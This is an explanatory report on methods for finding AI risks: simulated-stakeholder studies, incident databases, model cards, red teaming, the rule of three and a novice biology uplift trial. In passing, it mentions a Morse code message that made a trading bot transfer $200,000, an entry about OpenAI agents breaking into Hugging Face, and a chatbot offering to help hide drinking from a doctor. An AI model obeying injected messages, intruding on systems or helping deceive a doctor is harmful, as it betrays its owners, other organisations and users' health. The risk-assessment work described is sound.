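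The researchers also recruited 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. In each group, 24 people worked unaided and the other 18 could ask an AI system for suggestions while they filled in the wheel.

| Source | Different risks per use | Judged systemic, per use |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27–47 | 21–32 risks |
| Experts, unaided | 7–17 | 2–7 risks |
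| Laypeople, unaided | 14–20 | 4–10 risks |
| Experts with AI suggestions | 23–32 | 43–63% of the list |
| Laypeople with AI suggestions | 13–23 | 43–63% of the list |

Other experts made these judgements without knowing whether a person or a model had suggested each risk. The definition they used, adapted from guidance under the EU AI Act, is narrower than the everyday sense of a risk that spreads through society. It requires a significant impact on international markets, through either a product's reach or effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The legal definition was meant for general-purpose models, but Fröhling and colleagues applied it to particular uses.

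The kinds of risk also differed by source. For the griefbot, the agents predicted that lawsuits over avatars would overload the courts and that mourning rituals would lose legal recognition. Laypeople described risks to individuals, such as losing the ability to deal with reality. Across all four uses, the human participants named no political or economic risks. Raters found the human participants' risks less original than the agents', but more likely and more severe.

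Fröhling and colleagues then interviewed seven people they call domain leaders about the three less mature products. The leaders found the agents' lists broad and said that some of the risks had never occurred to them. They rejected other entries as too generic, such as a data breach, which could happen with any AI system, or too vague, such as "changes in family values". One leader thought it a stretch to blame griefbots for suicide rates. Another dismissed the decline of children's social skills because "life will find a way", which shows that an expert can reject a risk for fairly weak reasons.

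More usefully, they added 19 risks. A child might tell only the toy that somebody is hurting them, and the school and the police might never find out. Children might grieve when the maker discontinues a toy they love. Griefbots might take over practical matters such as arranging a funeral, which families and religious communities have traditionally handled. An assisted-dying app might create a grey market in drugs, or steer women towards death in places where they have little access to care. These risks are more specific than most of the agents' entries, and designers could act on several of them straight away, for example by deciding what happens when a child reports abuse to the toy.

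### How far the comparison can be trusted

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply breadth and people judgement. The gap in the table is large, but the way the researchers ran the exercise probably widened it.

Every human participant worked alone, whereas people usually fill in a Futures Wheel as a team and build on each other's answers. Workshops that Zhou and colleagues used as data in a later study allow a rough comparison. In those workshops, 45 AI practitioners brainstormed about companion chatbots in eight groups of four to seven, starting from a blank page. They produced 244 distinct risks, or about 30 per session of an hour and three quarters, which is roughly what a set of six agents produced in one run. The exercises differed in method and probably in how strictly the researchers merged duplicates, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest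 that the human lists in the first study were short largely because participants worked alone.

The agents also had more attempts than the people, who each filled in one wheel. The study's averages are per wheel, so repetition didn't inflate them directly, but the number of different risks the agents found kept rising until about the twentieth run. A risk with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each independent run has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs. Running the agents again costs very little, which is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't show how well a model reasons compared with an expert.

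Some of the risks the agents listed are hard to tell apart. Of the 21 for the companion chatbot, three describe a burden on health services: one from worsening mental and physical health, another from declining mental health, and the third from a rise in mental-health emergencies. The software for removing duplicates kept all three, but a human editor would probably merge them.

A bigger problem is that the agents' instructions for the last ring drew on the same legal definition of "systemic" that the raters later applied, so the agents had the rating criteria when they wrote. Their entries are full of phrases such as "worldwide" and "across populations". A layperson who writes that someone may lose touch with reality might have millions of people in mind, but a rater would see only a risk to one person. The raters also disagreed. Of two leaders who read the agents' list for the assisted-dying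 app, one judged 58 per cent of the risks systemic and the other 92 per cent. Different panels rated the agents' lists (170 experts) and the human lists (120), which could explain part of the difference. And because unaided experts named only 7 to 17 risks per use, changing the verdict on one risk moves their percentage by 6 to 14 points.

No later event has confirmed any of these judgements. Raters thought the risks the agents identified for the AI toy were the most likely of the four sets, but the toy was still in beta, and nobody yet knows whether children who grow up with one will think less critically.

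The study also sorted people by expertise, so it doesn't compare people who have experience with the technology to people who don't, which is the comparison that matters most for participation. Someone who talks to a griefbot of her mother every Sunday and someone who has never heard of one would both count as laypeople. The formula at the start of this section gives a reason to expect very different lists from these two people, but the results can't confirm or refute it.

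### Different starting lists

In their September 2026 study, introduced in the previous section, Zhou and colleagues did choose participants by experience. Their 40 young people were mostly frequent users of AI chatbots, and 13 said that technology had already harmed them in some way. The study isn't independent of the first one, because Edyta Bogucka and Daniele Quercia co-wrote both. Quercia also co-wrote the paper that the practitioners' workshops came from.

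Six of the 11 teams started from the simulated stakeholders' list and five from the practitioners' list. Teams with the simulated list named 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring of the wheel, so the whole difference came from the outer rings. Teams with the simulated list averaged 8.7 risks in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the others averaged 5.2 in each.

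The two published starting lists contain 20 risks each. The practitioners' list has six under the heading "systemic impact" and the simulated one has four, so the teams with the simulated list weren't simply copying a longer set of social risks. Copying is a more plausible explanation for the technical risks. The simulated list has ten technical entries and the practitioners' list has six, and teams with the simulated list named 3.5 risks per team in the category of system failures and limitations, while the other teams named none. Only the practitioners' list includes the risk that users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes, which is what happened to the young man in the invented hospital case.

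Zhou and colleagues describe some of the differences as significant but report no statistical test. The sample is 11 teams, so one or two talkative teams could account for much of the gap. Every team also started with a list, so the result could mean that the simulated list helped its readers or that the practitioners' list held its readers back.

The paper's abstract and text don't quite match. According to the abstract, teams with the simulated list found more "environmental" risks. The results give no separate figure for the environment, only an average for "Socioeconomic & Environmental" risks, which rose from 2.4 to 5.6. The entire increase could be in risks about jobs and inequality. The abstract also calls the participants non-Western, while the text describes their backgrounds as predominantly non-Western, and eight of the 40 gave their ethnicity as White. Ethnicity doesn't show where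 a person grew up, so readers can't use these figures to check either description.

Zhou and colleagues also use "systemic" differently from the earlier study, in which raters applied the term using a legal definition. Here it refers to consequences in the second and third rings, which can be minor. For example, if a user stays up talking to her chatbot, misses her bus and argues with her manager, the argument is a third-order consequence that affects two people. More entries in the outer rings show that a team followed its chains of consequences further, which is useful, but they don't show that it found more dangers to society.

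### How the simulated list came about

Zhou and colleagues began with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. They asked a language model playing each role who else the chatbot would affect or who could influence it, and repeated the question for each new role. The model then played all the roles and passed risks between them along a network. A "small-world" network, in which a few links join clusters of closely related roles, worked best.

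The researchers ranked the risks using betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of the roles that raised it. Incompatibility with existing infrastructure, which the simulated product manager named, got the lowest mark for novelty, and unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, which the simulated parent named, got the highest. The parent role connected home life with the technical roles.

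Adding roles to the original five raised average novelty from 2.36 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. A single model asked to act as an expert scored 2.32. This agrees with the group model, in which adding someone with a different perspective helps more than asking the same few roles again.

But there is some reason to doubt these scores. Raters gave over-reliance on companion chatbots the highest possible mark for novelty, although it is among the best-documented risks of these chatbots, as Zhou and colleagues themselves note. The mark therefore reflects the raters more than the risk. The evaluation also used only simulated risks that matched one of the practitioners' 244, so any risk that appeared only in the simulation received no score, even though finding risks that practitioners miss is the main reason to build the tool.

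### Can simulated stakeholders stand in for real ones?

The case for simulation is mostly practical. Agents don't get tired or defer to the most senior person, and an organiser can run them again overnight after changing the product. They can cover roles that are hard to recruit, such as regulators or people in the middle of a crisis. Several of Fröhling and colleagues' leaders said that a ready-made list saved them from starting from scratch and let them spend their effort on sorting and correcting. A small company that would otherwise rely on three engineers at a whiteboard is probably better off with a simulated parent than with none.

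The first objection is that the agents are not independent. Whether they are given six attitudes or sixty roles, they all run on one language model, so they resemble the 30 colleagues from a single office. In Fröhling and colleagues' experiment, the mix of risk types was almost the same from run to run, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. This shows only that this model, with these instructions, had little left to add, and not that the list was nearly complete. If a model has no chance of naming a risk, then p = 0, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs. The agents named no environmental risks for any of the four products, while the leaders soon thought of the electronic waste from discarded toys.

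Newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 mini was already a small, cheap model when the researchers chose it, and in a trial GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run. But all three models they tried listed almost no consequences for the environment, so a stronger model may not fill that gap.

A more direct test compares the risks that simulated stakeholders name with those that real people name. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44 per cent, matched at least one risk from the simulations or the simpler baselines. Two groups of people might not overlap any more than that, but the paper does not report how far the eight workshops agreed with one another, so it is unclear whether 44 per cent is poor or about as good as one can expect. The practitioners all used companion chatbots, but most were highly educated AI specialists, so matching their list does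 not show that the simulations would match the list of, say, isolated pensioners.

Whether simulations can replace participants also depends on what participation is for. If its only purpose is to find risks, a simulation that found the same ones would be enough. Kieslich and colleagues also want affected people to take part because deciding what counts as a harm is a use of power. However good the model, a simulated patient can't refuse to cooperate, complain that she is being asked the wrong question, or come back next year to ask what the company did about her answer.

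Zhou and colleagues accept much of the criticism of their tool. They warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may be caricatures, and that companies must not give auditors or regulators the output in place of evidence from real people. They recommend running the simulation before a workshop, partly to decide whom to invite. If simulating a mental-health advocate repeatedly turns up serious risks, the organiser has a reason to pay a real advocate to attend.

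That seems the right use on current evidence, and it would also allow a better experiment than either study ran. An organiser could give the same blank wheel to real nightly users and to agents playing nightly users, keep the two groups apart, and compare their lists.

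## How incident records and model documentation reveal risks

An incident record can capture a harm that nobody imagined beforehand, but somebody has to notice the harm afterwards. Even then, it can be left out at several stages before it reaches a database. The invented hospital case, in which a young man lost the chatbot character he knew, illustrates these stages.

### From an event to an entry

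Incident records can miss harms that develop gradually or that the people affected never learn about. When a man is hospitalized, his parents notice that something is wrong. If he had instead called his friends slightly less often each month for three years, no day would have stood out, and he might never have thought of himself as harmed. Other harms go unnoticed because nobody tells the people affected. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a recent case of hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. An applicant who gets no interview seldom learns that a program ranked her low.

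Someone then has to connect the harm with AI. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell the human editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of such cases, to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. People may disagree about the cause. For example, a young man's mother may blame a chatbot while his doctor writes "depression" in the notes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that sometimes nobody can answer the editors' question, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise and the system's logs may no longer exist. Harms with several causes tend to drop out of the record at this step. A scam with a cloned voice is easier to connect with AI, since the victim can at least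 identify the call that cost her the money.

Next, the case has to become public. AIID editors work mainly from news stories, court filings and other open sources, so the family needs a journalist, a lawyer or someone willing to post about it. A family that wants privacy tells nobody, and a newspaper that ran a similar story last month may not run another. Direct reports from users, which a later section covers, don't depend on press coverage, but embarrassment can still deter people from making them. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, famous companies and the English-language press, and to underrepresent marginalised groups and harms that look like ordinary administration.

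A search of Kosovo's local press shows how many incidents the usual process can miss. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, Atherton looked for earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 13 of the 148 incidents that editors added to the AIID between May and July 2026 name Kosovo in their titles, although fewer than two million people live there. Nobody knows in how many other countries the same search would find as many incidents.

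An editor then requires five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, a harm or credible near miss, and adequate evidence. The hospital story would probably pass. A chatbot outage that drew thousands of complaints would not, unless somebody documented a serious consequence. A survey showing that heavy users of companion chatbots grow lonelier on average would also fail, because Atherton and McGregor don't count a statistical pattern as an incident when it can't be traced to particular cases. For a slow harm like dependence, though, such a survey may be the best evidence anyone can collect.

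These losses multiply. Suppose a deepfake scam is twice as likely as a case of slow dependence to pass each of four steps: being noticed, linked to AI, published and accepted into the database. If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold 2⁴ = 16 scams for every case of dependence.

### Who classifies the records

How an incident is classified affects who will find it. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks, runs a tracker in which a language model sorts AIID incidents by type of risk, cause and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version. The model, Claude Sonnet, read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and assigned categories. It then rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the reports had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about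 20 per cent of the severity ratings were one or two points away from a human reader's.

Human reviewers also disagree about how to classify incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then compared the classifications of eight language models with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's labels matched these on all five classification schemes at least as well as the reviewers' original labels had matched each other.

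That is a modest standard for severity, and the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to develop them, so the result probably makes the model look better than it is. They plan a larger study. The tracker also allows only one risk category per incident. The hospital case could be filed under overreliance or system failures, and a researcher who searches only the category that wasn't chosen will miss it.

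### Three databases and their entry rules

The AIID's tests are stricter than those of the two other large collections, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository and a monitor run by an intergovernmental body, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Collection | What qualifies | Where entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
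| AIID | A specific event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Public reports that human editors review | Incident numbers up to 1618 in July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public reports | More than 1,000 in an undated description |
| OECD monitor | An event in which AI caused harm or plausibly could | News articles that language models sort | About 17,048 in September 2026 |

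The AIID figure is the highest incident number in use, and the true count may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. AIAAIC has the loosest wording, since it can cover controversies without a proven injury and algorithms that are not AI. The figure for its size comes from beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, a repost of the project's own description, and is probably well out of date.

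The OECD's total is larger because it automates collection and uses a broader rule for what to include. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups concern AI. One language model discards the irrelevant groups, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. The OECD gives two different figures for how many entries this produces, around 10 a day and around 30 a day.

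The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. If the young man's family sued two years later, the lawsuit could become a second entry, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the first. The monitor can also combine unrelated events. In OECD's *AIM* (2025), the monitor's public listing, one entry from September 2026 covers both a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two other entries, a day apart, appear to describe the same disclosure by Anthropic. A careful editor would probably catch both mistakes, but no team of editors could read 150,000 articles a day.

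The OECD's broader rule matters more when comparing totals. Of sixteen entries that the OECD displayed from the first half of September 2026, eight were hazards. In one, the head of an Australian bank warned that AI might lead to large job cuts. In another, two people disagreed about whether AI would crash the price of bitcoin. The AIID's rules normally exclude such forecasts, so the OECD's 17,048 entries don't represent ten times as many harms as the AIID's 1,618.

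### Incidents, issues and variants

People submitted so many warnings to the AIID that its editors had to decide what to do with them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that did not meet the database's criteria for inclusion, and gives three examples. One reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor", but described no harm from it. Another warned that deepfakes endangered online relationships, but named no case. In the third, researchers had shown that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a road.

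McGregor and colleagues created a second category for these reports, the *issue*, an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They compare issues with vulnerabilities in computer security, which can exist for years before an attacker uses them.

An incident record requires a date, a place and a victim, which a risk that has caused no event doesn't have. Including such risks would also spoil the records as evidence of what has happened. If warnings counted as incidents, a bank chief executive's speech about AI risks would raise the total even if nothing had happened. Anyone looking for foreseen risks has to search the reports classed as issues instead.

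Only some near misses count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. They usually don't count one when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A company would want to know about both faults, since the second might recur when the safeguard fails.

Harms that develop slowly are even harder to fit into the definition of an incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. They also see no easy choice between one record for each family and one for the whole scandal, which is how the AIID records it.

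Editors can record repeated harms under a third category, the *variant*, which is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. If a second user of the same companion app were hospitalized after the same model change, an editor could record a variant, whereas a case involving a different app would only be related. The category suits popular chatbots, which can repeat the same fault with many users.

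### Why counts are not rates

Journalists and policymakers often want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and the databases seem to offer an answer. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, used AIID figures to show that reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. But the number of records depends on three things:

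records = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In the following invented example, the first row shows a companion app's first year, with 10 incident records. The other two rows show two possible second years, each with 20 records.

| | Conversations | Harms per conversation | Harms | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
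| Second year, more use | 400 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Second year, more reporting | 200 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Incident records for an app can double from one year to the next even as each conversation becomes half as dangerous. The records alone can't show whether the increase came from more use, in which case twice as many people were hurt, or from more reporting, in which case the number of people hurt didn't change. A health service would care if twice as many people were hurt, even if the app had become safer.

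Aviation deaths can be compared with the amount people fly. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970 after adjusting for passenger miles. AI companies could similarly count conversations or hours of use, but to calculate a rate of harm, outsiders would need those figures and an estimate of how many harms go unrecorded. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI use has become safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits.

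The entries also vary widely in how much they cover. One AIID incident covers more than 8,000 users of the messaging service Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned them by mistake, while two delivery robot crashes into bus shelters in Chicago are recorded as separate incidents. Editors also keep adding old cases. In 2026, they added a June 2021 arrest in which Maryland police allegedly relied on a mistaken facial-recognition lead. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years therefore keep changing.

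Percentages have the same problem. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35 per cent of all incidents and 57 per cent of those from 2025, and 329 of the 426 incidents in this group involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Cheap tools for copying faces and voices have probably made such crimes more common. But scams also pass easily through the steps described above, so the percentage doesn't measure how common they are compared with other harms, such as unfair decisions about welfare payments.

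The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The number of such incidents could still have grown. For example, if they rose from 50 of 100 incidents to 80 of 320, their share would halve while their number grew by 60 per cent. Only 2 per cent of recorded incidents arose before deployment, partly because editors normally exclude errors that occur only in testing.

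### What records are good for

These distortions affect totals much more than single cases. One sound report is enough to show that a harm can happen, even if many similar cases are missing. Readers have to check the report, though, because AIID editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

Incident records are most valuable for harms that would be hard to think of in a workshop. In Atherton's list, scammers reportedly sent AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to their owners and asked for money to pay a vet. An apparently AI-generated image reportedly misled the authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, during a search for an escaped wolf. Somebody reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. A team filling in a Futures Wheel might well have written "fraud" or "misinformation", but those categories are too general for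 a vet or a search party to know what to watch for.

Incident records also show how AI systems behave around people and organisations that the developer didn't choose. A robotaxi that drives slowly and stops when unsure may do well on a test track, but in Austin one reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. To foresee that, an analyst would have to include the ambulance crew in the system being analysed, which is the boundary problem described earlier for hazard analysis. A journalist can report the incident without first deciding where the system's boundary lies.

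Testers can reuse material from incident records. McGregor and colleagues wanted to collect variants partly to build large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use to test new systems. For the companion app, such a set might contain the messages users sent in the week after their character changed.

### What model cards contain

Developers can warn about a model before it harms anyone. They usually do this in a model card, a document that accompanies the model and states its uses, limits, test results and known risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as they stood in July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

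| Cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 14% |
| With actual risk information | 9,668 | 2% |
| With risk information not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85 per cent of the risk sections contained no substantive information. In nearly all of these (52,983 model cards), the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Most of the others referred the reader to a different card.

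Many developers train an existing model further for a new purpose. Copying the warnings from the original model's card is easier to defend than leaving the template blank, because the new model may well keep the old one's faults. But the new purpose can bring new risks. If someone trains a general model to play an affectionate companion, the copied warnings are unlikely to mention what happens when the character changes.

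Rao and colleagues also analysed a snapshot from October 2022, when 17 per cent of 32,111 cards had a risk section. By 2024 that share had fallen to 14 per cent, while the share of all cards containing actual risk information had fallen from about 13 per cent to 2 per cent. (The paper gives two totals for the 2022 risk sections, and using the higher one would raise the 13 per cent to 16.) The number of cards with actual risk information more than doubled over the same period, from 4,179 to 9,668, but the number without it grew much faster.

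The counts give a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users, so they don't show how often people use a model without a warning. They are also more than two years old, and they leave out the often much longer system cards that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish for models they don't share on Hugging Face.

Rao and colleagues compiled 2,863 distinct risks from the cards with original text. Discrimination and toxic content account for 44 per cent, and failures and technical limits for 37 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent concern overreliance or loss of human agency, the category closest to the young man's attachment. That small share is partly to be expected, because a person who uploads a language model can measure its errors but may never learn that somebody has built a companion out of it.

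Some entries are much more useful than others. The warning in one card that the model "makes mistakes" applies to every model. Other cards list specific problems, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), with particular dialects, or with recognising fear. The companion company could act on any of these. If the listed problem is recognising fear, the company's engineers can write a few hundred messages like those a frightened user might send and see how the chatbot replies.

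## What testing can and cannot find

If a model card lists difficulty recognising fear as a limitation, the companion company can test for it, but its engineers first need a way to measure it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which testers select a target such as a risk, define something observable to represent it, measure that, and judge the result against a standard for what is good enough. The engineers' test has six steps when the practical work is included.

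1. *Name a risk.* A user in danger writes to the chatbot, the chatbot misses the fear in her message, and she gets no help.
2. *Choose a measurable stand-in.* The engineers can't observe whether help would have reached her, so they count how often the chatbot acknowledges the fear or asks about it.
3. *Build tasks.* They write 400 messages that a frightened user might send.
4. *Run the system.* They send each message to the version of the chatbot that customers use, with the same settings.
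5. *Score the replies.* Two readers, or a second language model, mark each reply as a pass or a fail.
6. *Infer to real use.* If 380 replies pass, the engineers conclude that the chatbot will miss about 5 per cent of frightened users.

The engineers can do the first five steps carefully and still be wrong at the sixth, because frightened people don't always sound frightened. A woman who is afraid of her brother might write only that he has come home early, and an engineer is unlikely to think of that message. The 5 per cent figure applies only to the 400 messages, and it doesn't settle whether missing one user in twenty is acceptable. As Weidinger and colleagues point out, that judgement depends on values as well as technique, and so does the choice of what to test.

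Human scorers are slow and expensive, and disturbing material can harm them, so testers often use a language model to score replies instead. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a scorer from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots. They also consider this method better suited to detecting harmful replies than omissions, which is a problem here because the engineers are looking for a question that the chatbot failed to ask.

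### Finding a risk that nobody has named

A test designed to find one risk will seldom find a different one. This is the main limitation of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let testers compare many models. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks for generative AI score single replies to single questions, and that it is hard to write tasks that naturally bring out a user's over-reliance. A benchmark can measure whether a companion chatbot gives a bad answer, but not whether a user who has had good answers every night for months still keeps in touch with his family.

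Capability tests measure what a model can do when pushed to its limit, for example whether it can break into a computer. Testers often switch off safeguards to find that limit. Like benchmarks, these tests depend on someone having listed the dangers to test for, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Red teams have more freedom. A tester trying to make the companion chatbot insult her may notice that it has offered to help her hide her drinking from her doctor, and she can investigate that instead. Weidinger and colleagues say that such probing can be quite exploratory and may reveal unexpected risks, although what a team notices depends partly on who its members are. The tester can't tell how often the chatbot makes this offer to ordinary users, since she chose her messages to cause trouble. Schwartz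 and colleagues therefore pair red teaming, to find failures, with field testing of regular use, to learn how far those failures extend.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a system or do without it, then compare the two groups. Random assignment makes a trial the best of these methods for showing that the system *causes* a harm. Researchers normally decide beforehand which outcomes to measure, so a trial designed to measure loneliness might miss an effect on sleep unless the researchers also read the chat logs or interview people.

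Monitoring after release probably has the best chance of finding a risk that nobody had named, because people use the system for purposes and in circumstances that the company didn't choose. Weidinger and colleagues add that some effects appear only after prolonged or frequent use, and few testers have time to wait for them. However, monitoring can find a risk only after the public has been exposed to it. The company also sees only what it records, so it won't know that a user has stopped ringing his sister if he doesn't mention it to the chatbot.

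### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures at all, people easily conclude too much from it. Suppose the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians set this probability at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

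When n trials produce no failures, 3/n is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, calls this the rule of three and recommends it for samples larger than 30.

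| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Kaplan's hundred healthy mice correspond to the first row. Even after 1,000 clean trials, which sounds like a thorough test, the limit is 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure, the company would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses it was worried about.

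The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the engineers produce 1,000 conversations by changing the names in ten scripts, they may have little more evidence than ten trials would give, and ten clean trials leave an upper limit of about 26 per cent.

Trials that don't resemble real use are a more serious problem. Suppose 1 per cent of real conversations last more than three hours, and the chatbot fails in half of those and in no others. If every test conversation lasts ten minutes, all 1,000 will pass. Yet 10 million uses would include 50,000 failures, well above the supposed limit. Engineers who suspected long conversations could test 1,000 of those instead. If none failed, they could put an upper limit of about 300 on failures among the 100,000 long conversations. They would need about 100,000 randomly drawn conversations to set the same limit, so a good guess about where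 a fault lies can greatly reduce the testing needed.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades and know some of its other problems. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 test conversations involve a bereaved user, the upper limit for bereaved users is about 6 per cent. The article also notes that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Regulatory guidance on medicines still favours the rule over rates calculated from voluntary reports, which have the gaps described in the previous section.

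### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The rule of three helps in choosing the size of a test, but a large test can still measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues recommend measuring a risk at three levels: what the model can produce, what happens when people use it, and what effects follow in society. Most published evidence on the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon comes from the first level. Leading models have outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models could meaningfully help novices.

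In the scenario behind this concern, someone with no laboratory training asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus, follows the instructions and succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this scenario at the second level. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

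The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the group with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the group without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other results point the same way. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the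 others.

Subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were far too high. The laboratory work was harder than the forecasters thought, with or without AI, and the models helped less than they expected. The participants' behaviour suggests why the benchmarks were a poor guide. Benchmark questions are usually written in an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

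This is useful evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial also differed from a real attack in several ways, and nobody knows which matters most. It left out much of the scenario, which made the job easier. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But participants also had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions, and had four hours of training in how to use the models, which made their job harder than a real attacker's.

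The result also comes from models that are now out of date. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models, and they expect novices to get better at using the technology. The trial gives a baseline for mid-2025, and a second trial with current models could show how much has changed.

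### When a score misleads

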